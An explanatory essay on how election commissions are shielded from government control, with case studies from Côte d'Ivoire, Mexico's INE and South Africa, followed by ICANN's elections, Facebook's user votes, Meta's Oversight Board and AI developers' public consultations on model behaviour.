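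Where nobody trusts any neutral person, the parties can fill the seats themselves. Joseph notes that party-appointed members can explain decisions to their own side, which makes an unwelcome result easier to accept. Much then depends on how the law divides the seats. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights considered this question in its 2016 ruling on Côte d'Ivoire's commission.

The country had fought a short civil war after the disputed presidential election of 2010, in which the commission and the Constitutional Council declared different winners. A law of 2014 gave the commission 17 members:

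| Who chose them | Seats |
|---|---|
| President of the republic | 1 |
| President of the National Assembly | 1 |
| Interior and finance ministers | 2 |
| Ruling party or coalition | 4 |
| Opposition parties | 4 |
| Civil society, including religious groups | 4 |
| Council that oversees the judges | 1 |

The ruling party and the opposition had four seats each, but the president, the two ministers and the Assembly's president also came from the governing side, which gave it eight seats, one short of a majority. An Ivorian human rights group, Actions pour la protection des droits de l'homme, took the state to the Court.

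The Court held that an electoral body is independent if it has administrative and financial autonomy and offers enough guarantees that its members are independent and impartial. It accepted that the Ivorian commission had institutional autonomy, but ruled that a commission must also have a balanced composition and that the public must be able to see it as independent and impartial. The Court found that the Ivorian commission's composition was not balanced, and that the state had broken Article 17 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance and violated citizens' rights to equal protection and to take part freely in government. It ordered the state to amend the law and report back within a year.

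This is a stricter test than counting the seats labelled "government", because it counts everyone the governing side chooses. It is also vague, because the Court did not say what division would be balanced, and in 2017 it found Côte d'Ivoire's request for an interpretation inadmissible.

Côte d'Ivoire passed a new law in August 2019, well after the deadline. It cut the commission to 15 members, with three from the ruling side, three from the opposition, six from civil society, one judge, and one each for the president and the interior minister. The government side's lead over the opposition narrowed to five seats against three, and it needed three of the other seven members to reach a majority of eight. Opponents sued again. In July 2020 the Court found that they had not proved the national commission biased, but it objected that ruling-party nominees chaired most of the local commissions.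 It also found that the law did not ensure that civic groups and opposition parties chose their own representatives.

By then the state had withdrawn the declaration that let individuals and private groups bring cases directly to the Court, after a separate dispute over an order in favour of Guillaume Soro, an opposition politician. The Court therefore lost most of its ability to hear further complaints from the country. The ruling on the commission had led to a more balanced law, but the opposition still did not trust the commission, and its main candidates boycotted the October 2020 presidential election partly for that reason. President Alassane Ouattara won about 95 per cent of the vote, and dozens of people died in unrest surrounding the election.

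### Party nominees or experts

Expert commissions keep parties out, as Nigeria does by barring party members. They can decide quickly, and their members don't depend on a party for their next job. Joseph points out that people in a divided country will still assign experts to a side because of a past job, their language or their ethnicity. If the government has quietly chosen sympathetic experts, the commission has no opposition members to notice.

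Failures are easier to see in a commission nominated by parties. Cheeseman and Elklit use Albania as their example of too much partisanship. The parties there nominated all seven commissioners, and the most important decisions needed five votes. Two months before the 2013 election, the governing majority replaced a member whose party had just joined the opposition. The three remaining opposition nominees resigned, leaving four members, too few to certify the result. The government lost clearly and conceded, so the deadlock did little harm. In a closer race, either side could have used it to keep the result in doubt.

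Sham parties can also distort a party commission. Joseph warns that if every party gets a seat whatever its size, a government can gain members by sponsoring small parties that vote with it. For example, a ruling party facing three opposition parties has one seat out of four, but if it sets up three friendly parties, its side has four out of seven. Something similar happened in Ukraine's 2012 parliamentary election, where the authorities filled seats on district commissions by a single draw among the parties. Parties with only a handful of candidates won seats in every district, while UDAR, which finished third in the national vote, got almost none. Many of the small parties' members appeared to be working for larger ones. Allotting seats by votes won at the last election prevents this tactic, but it also excludes new parties such as Hungary's Tisza.

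The chair's powers can undo a balance between the other members. If each side has four members and a chair from the ruling side has a casting vote, the ruling side wins every party-line vote five to four. South Korea's chair also has a casting vote, but the commission has nine members, so it matters only when someone is absent or a seat is empty. By custom, the chair there is a Supreme Court justice. Hungary's chair decides which proposals the members vote on, and this power is harder to counter because members can reject a draft but cannot propose an alternative.

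Studies of Latin America find that expert commissioners do slightly better than party nominees, but the region's legislators have more confidence in elections when parties take part in appointments. Countries tend to put party nominees on a commission because the parties already distrust one another, so that distrust may explain the nominees' worse results.

A sensible rule is to use experts where an institution outside the government's control can choose them, and party nominees where none exists. Many countries mix the two so that neutral members can break ties. Mozambique's commission has ten party nominees and seven members from civil society. Under the rules in force for the 2024 election, the ruling party, Frelimo, had five of the ten, so it needed only four of the seven civil society members for a majority. That election was followed by accusations of fraud and months of deadly protests,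 and European Union observers reported unjustified changes to results. When neutral members decide every contested vote, choosing them is the most important appointment power, so the law should protect that choice at least as carefully as the parties' own seats.

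## Tenure, removal, budgets and legal powers

A carefully chosen commissioner may still give in to a government that controls her tenure, her pay or the money for printing ballot papers. Constitutional and legal protections are meant to take these decisions away from the government. These protections depend on one another, because a government that cannot dismiss a commissioner may still be able to cut her budget.

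### Fixed terms without reappointment

Joseph advises fixed terms longer than the government's. In South Korea, for example, commissioners serve six years and the president five. He also prefers a single term, because a commissioner who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it.

Even where commissioners cannot be reappointed, the government may be able to reward them in other ways. India's commissioners serve for six years or until they turn 65, whichever comes first, but a panel with a government majority can promote one of them to chief, as it did Gyanesh Kumar. The age limit also shortens many terms. If the government appoints a retired civil servant aged 63, it can fill the seat again two years later.

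### How far staggered terms help

If the government chooses every replacement, staggering commissioners' terms so that they end at different times delays its control of the commission but does not prevent it. For example, if nine members serve nine-year terms and three are replaced every three years, a government will have filled six of the nine seats by the second renewal, which comes between three and six years after it takes office.

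Staggering terms changes when a government fills seats on the commission, but not how many it fills on average. That average is the number of seats multiplied by the government's years in office and divided by the length of a term. With nine seats, six years in office and nine-year terms, it is 9 × 6 ÷ 9 = 6.

| Renewal of a nine-member commission | Seats a six-year government fills | Years in office before it has chosen five members |
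|---|---|---|
| All nine seats every nine years | Nine (two chances in three) or none | 0 to 9 |
| Three seats every three years | Six | 3 to 6 |
| One seat every year | Six | 4 to 5 |
| One seat every two years, with 18-year terms | Three | 8 to 10 |

Small, frequent renewals are safer. If a government lasts four years and takes office at a random point in the cycle, it has a one-in-three chance of filling six seats on a nine-member body renewed every three years. With yearly renewals, it always fills four, one short of a majority. Longer terms reduce the number of seats it fills further, but a country may then have to keep a bad appointee for 18 years.

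Members of the eleven-seat council of Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) serve staggered nine-year terms. The ruling coalition has had enough votes to choose councillors on its own since 2024, but by the end of November 2026 it had filled only three seats that way.

Early departures can defeat staggered terms. If every new member got a full nine years, a government about to lose an election could ask its allies on the commission to resign and replace them with people whose terms would outlast its successor. Mexico's constitution limits this. If an INE president leaves after less than six years, the replacement serves only the rest of the term, according to Excélsior's *Escándalo por contratos y videos terminó por tirar a Taddei del INE*. Staggering also fails if a government can add seats, as India's did twice.

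### Removal and pay

Kenya's 2010 constitution allows the removal of election commissioners only on listed grounds, including gross misconduct and serious violations of the law. Joseph recommends that removal require either proof of wrongdoing or support from several parties.

Requiring proof of wrongdoing before a commissioner can be removed gives limited protection. Commissions buy huge quantities of equipment in a hurry, so a determined investigator can often find a broken procurement rule, and Ghana's president removed a chair on that ground. The protection therefore depends largely on who investigates and whether they would look as hard at a chair the government likes. A government can also avoid the removal procedure by abolishing the post, as India's did in 1990, or by passing a law that ends every member's term, as Thailand's junta-appointed legislature did.

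Indian law bars any cut in the chief commissioner's salary after appointment, so a government cannot punish an unwelcome decision by reducing it. A legislature can still save money by setting a lower salary for future appointees, which gives it no influence over current ones.

### Money and staff

The way a government pays a commission affects its independence, as does the amount. If the government pays in instalments, it can hold one back until the commission drops a plan. If it approves each item separately, it can strike out voter education. Joseph therefore recommends that the commission receive its budget in a single payment at a fixed point in the year, and that the legislature approve that budget directly.

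Elections Canada receives part of its money under a standing law, for the expenses its mandate requires, and part through an annual vote in parliament. The government cannot use the first part as a threat during a dispute, because it does not need annual approval. However, legislators lose their yearly chance to question that spending before it happens.

In *New National Party v Government* (1999), the Constitutional Court of South Africa set out what an electoral commission's independence requires in funding and staffing. The case was mainly about a law that accepted only certain identity documents for voting, which the Court upheld, but the party also argued that the government had interfered with the Electoral Commission.

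According to the judgment, the government had trouble accepting the new commission. The Department of Home Affairs treated the commission as one of its own divisions and agreed with another department, without the commission's knowledge, that the money would pass through Home Affairs. When the chair, Johann Kriegler, protested, the department's head replied that his minister was still politically accountable for the commission. In October 1997 Kriegler asked the finance minister to approve staff regulations. The minister never answered in writing, and the commission eventually published them without his consent.

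The Court distinguished two parts of independence:

- Financial independence means access to the funds a commission reasonably needs. The commission does not set its own budget, but parliament must decide it, not the executive, and must give the commission a proper chance to defend its request.
- Administrative independence means control over matters directly connected with the commission's work. A department cannot tell it how to register voters or whom to employ. If the commission asks for staff to help with registration, the government must lend them if it can, and otherwise the commission must have the money to manage without them.

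The second part fits the country's *Electoral Commission Act, 1996*, which lets the commission hire staff, borrow them or take them on contract.

But the Court made no order against the government. The commission had not asked for one, and the judges thought it had kept its independence by refusing to comply and was well able to protect itself. That was a generous reading, since Kriegler had resigned in January 1999 after his disputes with the government. The judges also had too little evidence to set a standard for deciding whether a commission had enough money.

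Despite the electoral commission's legal protection, opposition parties in South Africa believed it strongly favoured the ruling African National Congress, according to Padmanabhan's *Democracy's Baby Blocks*, written after the country's second post-apartheid election.

### Making the rules hard to change

A simple majority in parliament can repeal these protections if they are set out in ordinary law. In 2014, Canada's parliament left the commission's standing funds unchanged but restricted its role in investigating campaign offences and what the chief electoral officer could say in public. A later parliament reversed much of this in 2018.

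New Zealand makes six features of its electoral law, called reserved provisions, harder to change than ordinary law. They include the voting age, the voting system and the drawing of boundaries. Changing one requires the votes of 75 per cent of all members of parliament, or 90 in a house of 120, or else a majority in a referendum. The reserved provisions do not cover the Electoral Commission's budget or appointments. The 75 per cent rule is not itself reserved, so a simple majority could legally repeal it and then change the six provisions. Their protection therefore depends mainly on parties continuing to respect the rule, as they have since parliament adopted its first version in 1956.

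A constitution is usually harder to amend than a statute, but the threshold is often a two-thirds majority, which one side has won in landslides in Hungary and Mexico. Detailed constitutional text also makes honest mistakes slow to fix. Joseph suggests a simpler safeguard of letting changes in electoral law take effect only after the next election, when the government that passed them may no longer be the one to benefit.

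Rules on how electoral reforms are made can also help. *How to reform elections democratically* (James, Aleksov and Loeber, 2026) examined reforms in 14 countries against principles such as openness, consultation and enough time, and found that only South Africa and Ghana broadly met them. In Hungary, a single member of parliament submitted a draft in November 2024 without public consultation, and parliament adopted it a month later. A rule requiring consultation would have given critics time to explain the change to the public, though Fidesz would still have had the votes to pass it.

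### Mexico: the courts, the constitution and the budget

In late 2022 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador failed to get the two-thirds vote he needed to change INE through the constitution. His coalition then amended ordinary laws in a package known as Plan B. Its main part, which took effect in March 2023, would have cut INE's structure and its councillors' pay, according to W Radio's *Corte invalida segunda parte del Plan B electoral* (2023). INE estimated that it would lose more than four-fifths of its career staff, who run its local offices during and between elections.

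Opponents filed 188 legal challenges to the package, according to IMCO's *La Suprema Corte y la reforma político-electoral* (2023), a bulletin from a Mexican think tank. INE brought one itself, and the Supreme Court suspended the main decree while it considered the case. The Court struck down the first part of the package on 8 May and the main part on 22 June, each time by nine votes to two. The 2024 elections therefore took place under the old rules.

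The judges ruled only on how Congress had passed the law. According to the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's press release, *Invalida la Corte la segunda parte del paquete de reformas político-electorales 2022-2023* (2023), the Court held that Congress had violated the principle of democratic deliberation, which requires that every group in the legislature can take part on equal terms. The ruling saved the jobs of INE's staff, but it did not settle whether a legislative majority could dismiss them if it followed the procedure.

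After the 2024 election the coalition amended the constitution so that voters elect the judges, and voters chose a new Supreme Court in June 2025. The two judges who dissented in June 2023 won seats, but none of the nine who struck down the law did, and most of those nine had chosen not to stand.

In February 2026 President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed a constitutional reform that would have cut the funding of INE, other electoral bodies and the parties by 25 per cent, according to La Razón's *Electoral acota pluris e INE, elimina PREP, reduce Senado* (2026). It failed in the Chamber in March because two of her allies, the Green and Labour parties, voted against it, as Expansión Política's *Claudia Sheinbaum revela su Plan B de la reforma electoral* (2026) reports. They objected to its effects on competition and on access to Congress, where small parties depend on proportional seats, rather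 than to the cut in INE's funding.

Sheinbaum followed with her own Plan B. Ovaciones' *Sheinbaum envía Plan B electoral con eje en austeridad* lists a rule that no electoral official may earn more than the president, and an end to senior officials' bonuses and medical insurance. These measures are much milder than the 2023 cuts. García's *INE inicia camino para implementar plan B de la reforma electoral* reports that INE has since begun to apply the reform, and that Taddei, then still its president, denied that this meant a loss of autonomy.

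The larger cut came through the annual budget, which needs only a simple majority in the Chamber. INE had asked for 42.3 billion pesos for 2027, when Mexicans will elect a new Chamber and thousands of local officials. In November the Chamber cut 6 billion from this request, or 14 per cent. It approved the budget as a whole by 372 votes to 102, according to El Financiero's *¿Megarrecorte de 6 mil millones de pesos al INE?* (2026). Subtracting the cut from the request leaves about 36.3 billion, the figure in Infobae's *Diputados aprueban nuevo recorte de mil millones de pesos al INE* (2026), though some outlets report 36.9 billion.

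Infobae reports that only 31.4 billion of the request was for INE's own work, and that the rest was for party funding and a possible referendum and recall vote. If the whole 14 per cent cut falls on INE's own work, it amounts to 19 per cent of that 31.4 billion. The cut to INE's own work will be smaller if it can drop the money it set aside for votes that may not happen.

Sheinbaum argued that the request was inflated and that the approved sum should be enough to organise the elections. She had already called the request excessive in September, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum pide al INE explicar presupuesto de 2027* (2026), weeks before the contracts scandal that led to Taddei's departure. The scandal made Sheinbaum's case easier to believe, but the contracts under federal audit total 514 million pesos, less than a tenth of the cut. A Labour Party deputy also moved 618 million pesos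 of INE's money to early education. Opposition deputies allege that it will go to childcare centres his party runs, according to El Financiero's *INE llega al pleno con la bolsa recortada* (2026).

Mexico's procedure looks acceptable under the South African Court's test because legislators, not the executive, made the decision. But that test assumes that a legislature will sometimes disagree with the executive. When one coalition controls both, the separation gives a commission little protection. A standing fund like Canada's would give it more, as long as the coalition did not change the law.

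Sheinbaum plans to present her reform again after the 2027 elections, as Diario de Yucatán's *Claudia Sheinbaum volverá a presentar propuesta de reforma electoral tras elecciones 2027* (2026) reports. The Chamber that votes on it will have been chosen in those elections, which the INE will run on a reduced budget.

### How much evidence there is for each rule

The evidence for individual rules is thin. Nascimento found that commissions whose chairs have secure tenure score slightly higher for actual independence, but that study has errors elsewhere. The closest thing to a test of single terms is Ferrer and colleagues' small comparison of Indiana's county clerks, who, unlike commissioners, are elected.

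The case for staggered terms, lump-sum budgets and protected pay comes mostly from practitioners. Joseph's advice on staggering cites International IDEA's own handbook, and some of his advice on budgets cites a training presentation and a filmed interview with an election expert. Practitioners have watched commissions struggle, so their advice deserves weight, but it cannot show how much difference a rule makes. With staggered terms, we can calculate with certainty when a government could gain control of a commission, but not whether elections are cleaner in the meantime.

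Better tests would be hard to run. Countries usually adopt these rules together, often in a new constitution, so researchers cannot easily separate their effects. The rules also matter most when a government wants to break them, which may happen once in twenty years. Mexico's experience suggests only that a court willing to enforce procedure can protect a commission's staff through one election.

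### Commissions that nobody can correct

Rules that stop a government from punishing an honest commission also protect a corrupt or biased one. James and colleagues report that in Venezuela, a commission that was not impartial used its regulatory power to restrict voting from abroad in the 2024 presidential election. It published no draft for parties to examine and gave no reasons for the change. In several Latin American countries the electoral authority is also the final court for election disputes, so no other branch of government can review its decisions.

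One answer is to separate the power to make rules from the power to apply them, or at least to require a published draft, a comment period and a right to challenge the rule in court before the vote. A legislature can also require regular reports. Joseph recommends a permanent committee on which no party has the advantage. India's commission publishes reports voluntarily but has no legal duty to report to parliament every year.

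The South African judgment distinguishes financial checks made before payment from those made afterwards. The Treasury had wanted to subject the commission to a general rule on grants, under which a Home Affairs official could have attached conditions to each payment and withheld the next one if he judged that the commission had not met its objectives. The Court found that this would undermine the commission's independence. It had no objection to internal audits and audited year-end accounts, which can expose waste without letting an official stop an election.

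Outside scrutiny of this kind reached INE's president, Guadalupe Taddei, slowly. In 2025 Morena's senators shelved an opposition senator's request for Taddei to explain a contract from an earlier job, according to Infobae's *Contratos, choferes fantasma y fiestas* (2026). Someone then complained to INE's internal control office that the man she had chosen as head of administration had been the legal representative of two INE suppliers. He left in April 2026. Newspapers published more about the suppliers in the autumn, and on 23 October the federal audit office opened its own inquiry, according to Quién's *Guadalupe Taddei* (2026).

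Taddei had insisted that she would not resign, but two days later she announced her resignation. Nobody had to use a removal procedure, and her nine-year term did not protect her from reporters or auditors. Audits are a vulnerable check, however, because the Chamber of Deputies elects the head of the audit office by a two-thirds vote, so the coalition that can on its own choose INE's next president can also choose who audits her.

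## Votes and oversight boards run by technology organisations

Election commissions depend on constitutions, courts and legislatures for protection, but a company that asks its users to vote has to create any such protections itself and can usually remove them. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, held a worldwide election for some of its directors in 2000. Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook, now Meta, let users vote on its terms of use and privacy policy. It later created the Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay up. Each organisation had a stake in what the voters or board members decided, as do the AI developers who now ask the public how their systems should behave.

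The table shows who controlled each stage.

| | ICANN, 2000 | Facebook, 2012 | Oversight Board | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the electorate? | ICANN's Board | Facebook | Nobody votes; Facebook chose the first members | OpenAI |
| Who set the question? | A committee of the Board named 18 candidates, and voters could add others | Facebook | Users and Meta bring cases, which the board judges by Meta's rules | OpenAI |
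| Who fixed the threshold? | ICANN's Board: 5,000 registered members | Facebook: 30 per cent of users | Facebook decided which rulings would bind it | There was none |
| Who counted? | A contractor, but ICANN checked each voter | An outside auditor confirmed the tally | The board's members decide cases | OpenAI |
| Who could cancel the process? | ICANN's Board | Facebook | Meta, by ending its funding | OpenAI |

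### ICANN's worldwide election

The original plan for ICANN gave nine Board seats to technical and commercial groups and nine to individual internet users. An appointed Board had to decide how users would choose their nine. In November 1999 it favoured letting them elect only a council, which would then pick the directors. Civic groups objected at the next meeting, in March 2000, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections. The Board changed its mind and let users elect five directors, one for each region of the world.

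Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register. ICANN expected about 20,000 people at most, but more than 158,000 applied. Its server was overloaded in the last days of registration, and an unknown number of people gave up. ICANN (2000) refused to extend the deadline because that would have pushed the election into the next year. Applicants then had to activate their membership with a number that ICANN sent by post, and some of the letters never arrived.

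| Region | Applied | Activated | Voted | Who nominated the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | The Board's committee |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | Members |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | Members |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | The Board's committee |
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | The Board's committee |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | |

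When internet users elected directors to ICANN's board, each region chose one, so a vote in Africa counted for about 136 times as much as a vote in Asia. ICANN's bylaws required directors from every region, but the technical and commercial groups had ignored this when they filled their own seats, so the rule had to be met through the users' seats alone.

Control over nominations caused the most argument. ICANN's draft rules required a candidate from outside the Board's nominating committee to win endorsements from 10 per cent of the registered members. Few would have managed this, because candidates could not see the membership list. The committee that designed the election, made up of two Board members and five outsiders, proposed 2 per cent instead, and the Board agreed. The change mattered because voters in Europe and North America elected candidates nominated by members. In North America,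 Karl Auerbach, a fierce critic of ICANN, led the count with 1,075 votes to 771 for Barbara Simons and 725 for Lawrence Lessig, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000), and won after the transfer of lower preferences.

A private company, election.com, ran the ballot and counted the votes, but ICANN kept the membership list. The company's computers had to check every voter with ICANN's computers before letting them in. The link failed on the first day and again in the last hour. About 2,800 people saw an error message, though all but 115 of them later voted. Election.com said afterwards that it would not run another election on those terms.

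Independent observation was weak. The Board chose a committee of individuals over an experienced observer organisation, but the committee never started work. Carter Center staff watched anyway, without an official role, and were present for the final count. Charles Costello, who wrote the Center's report, had helped design the election as a member of ICANN's committee, and acknowledges that this part of his work was not truly independent observation. The Markle Foundation paid for the Center's work and for part of the election.

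In a press release the day after the vote, the Carter Center (2000) judged that the tabulation appeared to reflect voters' choices accurately. Its full report raised doubts about voter registration. Someone with several email addresses could easily have registered more than once. People in Asia had apparently registered in batches, and a Japanese civic group reported that a company and some government agencies had solicited votes for a Japanese candidate. The Center found no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but it thought the integrity of the roll was virtually impossible to assess, a problem that an accurate count cannot fix.

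### How the Board ended the elections

The five winners took their seats, so the result did bind ICANN. But the Board kept the power to decide whether to hold another election, and users had still not elected anyone to four of their nine seats.

Two studies in 2001 recommended that ICANN continue to hold elections for some of its directors. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by research teams from around the world, found that people widely saw the election as legitimate despite its problems, and it recommended that users elect at least nine directors. The *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001), by ICANN's own At-Large Study Committee under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, rejected letting anyone with an email address vote as too expensive and too open to fraud. It proposed limiting the vote to domain name owners who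 paid a fee, because registrars already had some record of who they were. These voters would elect six of 19 directors.

The committee had heard the objection that the 13 directors not elected by users could abolish the elected seats, so it recommended requiring a supermajority for any later change to the structure. A two-thirds rule would require 13 of the 19 votes, so those directors could still make the change on their own. A three-quarters rule would require 15 votes, so at least two of the directors elected by users would have to agree.

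ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, opposed elections altogether. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), he called electing directors from a self-selected pool of unknown voters "fatally flawed". He argued that nobody could verify identities worldwide, that the issue had used up much of ICANN's small budget, and that governments had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers. He proposed a board of 15 trustees. Governments would nominate five and a committee another five, and the trustees would confirm all ten. The president and four others would sit by virtue of their posts.

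At its March 2002 meeting in Accra, ICANN's Board resolved that it was "not persuaded" that global elections were the only or the best way to represent the public, according to the *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002). The resolutions passed by 14 votes to 1, with two abstentions. An amendment calling for a way to choose successors to the elected directors failed by 12 votes to 5. Another, to extend the elected directors' terms until ICANN had finished its reforms, failed by 13 to 3.

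The minutes also show how the five elected directors voted. The three nominated by the Board's committee supported the resolutions. Of the two nominated by members, Auerbach voted against them and Andy Mueller-Maguhn abstained. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that control over nominations can matter as much as how votes are counted. In *Diary*, Auerbach (2002) complained that ICANN had not published the resolutions beforehand and that directors had received most of them only a few hours before the meeting. He was about to lose his seat, so he was hardly neutral.

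Bildt's committee shared the Board's reasonable worries about fraud and had proposed a smaller electorate that would be easier to verify, but the Board declined to try it. Most of the directors who made this decision had never stood for election by users. New bylaws took effect in December 2002, and ICANN's *Interim At-Large Advisory Committee* (2003) records that the Board then picked ten people for a committee to represent users. ICANN held no election to replace the five directors.

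### Facebook's user votes

In 2009, Facebook began letting users vote on proposed policy changes that drew enough comments. The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of all active users took part, and advisory otherwise. Facebook held two votes in 2012.

| | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Votes to keep the old policies | about 297,883 (87%) | 589,141 (88%) |
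| Votes needed for a binding result | about 253.5 million | about 300 million |
| Turnout | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| What Facebook did | Adopted its changes | Adopted its changes |

The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the June tally, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* bases the number of votes needed on the 845 million users in Facebook's stock-market filing. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) gives the December tally. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, wrote that the company had emailed users and put notices in their news feeds, and that an external auditor had confirmed the result.

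Facebook's December ballot included a proposal to abolish voting. Silicon Republic's *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow* (2012) describes how users could only keep the existing documents or approve all the proposed changes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, warned that the changes would also remove a spam control and combine users' data with data from Instagram, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). The ballot gave no option to users who were happy to share data but wanted to keep the right to vote.

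The 30 per cent rule also gave Facebook's supporters a reason not to vote. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 200 want the old policy and 150 want the new one. If all 350 vote, turnout passes 30 per cent and the old policy wins. If the 150 abstain, only 200 people vote, the result is advisory, and the company can adopt the new policy. In practice this made no difference because turnout was far below the threshold. The December vote would have needed about 450 times as many voters to reach it.

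Facebook said it ended the system because the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The company could also fairly say that the voters were not typical, since people who object to a change are more likely to vote on it, so the 88 per cent majority does not establish what a billion users wanted. But the low turnout doesn't show that they agreed with Facebook either, and the company had chosen the rule that left the decision to it when too few people voted. ICANN could never have reached a turnout of 30 per cent of the world's internet users, but it measured participation against a roll of people who had signed up, and 44 per cent of them voted.

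Schrage pointed out that comments had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and data-sharing with affiliated companies. Users therefore had some influence on the wording, but none on whether Facebook kept the vote.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board, a small group of lawyers, journalists and human rights advocates, the power to overrule the company on individual posts, instead of asking all users. It also put a trust between itself and the board. The design resembles an expert election commission in several ways.

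After a public consultation, Facebook (2019) agreed that it should not choose every member of its Oversight Board and said it would pick a small initial group to help select the others. It planned for 40 members. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, reports that Facebook appointed the first 20 in May 2020. The people who helped choose later members therefore owed their seats to Facebook, although the company's influence should fade as they leave.

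The Oversight Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) gives members staggered three-year terms. Members can serve up to three terms, and the trustees oversee renewals. The usual objection to renewable terms is weaker here than on an election commission, because a member who wants another term has to please the trustees, not Meta.

The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. In its report on the consultation, Facebook (2019) explained that it gave this power to the trust because people had worried about the company holding it. As with election commissioners, how well this rule protects members depends largely on who investigates an alleged breach. *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Facebook, 2019) states that the trust also formally appoints members and reviews the annual budget, and that the board has its own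 staff. The trustees include a corporate trustee, a Delaware trust company.

Meta provides all of the Oversight Board's money. It put $130 million into the board's trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million over three years, as Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reports. The Oversight Board says these contributions are irrevocable and that the trust can spend them only on the board. Meta therefore cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back what it has paid, so the board is better protected from its funder than many election commissions are from their treasuries.

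Meta can still decide how much to give next time. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, compared with an average of $50 million a year under its 2022 commitment. In May 2026 it committed more money to fund the board through 2028, but Tolomia (2026) reports that the amount was not disclosed. A board that needs a new commitment every few years has some reason to avoid rulings that would make Meta regret paying for it, even if nobody at Meta ever mentions funding.

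The limits on the board's powers matter more. Its decisions on particular posts bind Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said they would do so even if he disagreed, according to Scroll.in. But its views on Meta's policies are advisory opinions under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta writes the rules that apply to everyone and the board interprets them, so the board can make Meta restore a post but cannot make it change the rule that led to the removal.

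Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post and, since April 2021, when it leaves one up. Meta can also refer questions to the board and withdraw them. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The board called the withdrawal "disappointing" but had no power to prevent it. Election commissions have a similar weakness when their members can vote only on what the chair puts before them.

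### Who controls AI developers' consultations

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted online on statements and could add their own. The two organisations chose how to recruit people and wrote the first statements. Researchers then merged similar statements and turned the popular ones into principles, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model. Working with an outside partner left Anthropic with less control than it would have had alone, but the result did not bind the company. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

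For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI selected the participants, wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Its staff turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI had already run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, according to its post on an earlier version of the Spec.

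OpenAI was not obliged to change anything in response to its collective alignment survey, whatever the turnout or majority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of OpenAI's "public feedback mechanisms", which is a fair description because the company makes the final decision. OpenAI released the survey data, so outside researchers can check its comparison of the answers with the Spec.

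## Which lessons apply to a body that collects people's instructions for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public how their models should behave, but kept the right to ignore the answers. Some researchers want the answers to have more influence, and a few want a collective process to instruct even a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. A public-input body would then have to decide who takes part, ask the questions, and count and certify the answers, which is much the same job as an election commission's.

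### Who the proposals put in charge

One early proposal would leave the AI to work out what people want. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes, a superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, wherever most of them would then want the same things. Yudkowsky meant this only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. There would be no votes for outsiders to recount.

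Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, also want the most powerful systems to follow "the will of humanity". They propose using tools that help large groups deliberate. Governments, companies and NGOs already use such tools.

Several later proposals have citizens write or choose an AI's "constitution", the written principles a developer uses to train it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) is the most detailed. A lottery would pick a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from texts submitted by AI developers, research groups and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. Federal agencies would require the models they buy to follow one of the three. A government office, the Center for AI Standards and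 Innovation, would vet the council's training material and analyse the submissions.

Other papers name the kind of institution but not its design. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) wants the public to take part in drafting and insists that the authority belong to public institutions, though he regards his scheme as only one possible path. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests statutes or agency rules for AI that governments use, and industry codes supervised by a regulator for private systems with public effects. For state-built models, *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that a committee filter citizens' suggestions.

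The essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, with Audrey Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and national governments. Connected by Data hosts the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for global citizen deliberation, though the campaign expects that another host may take over.

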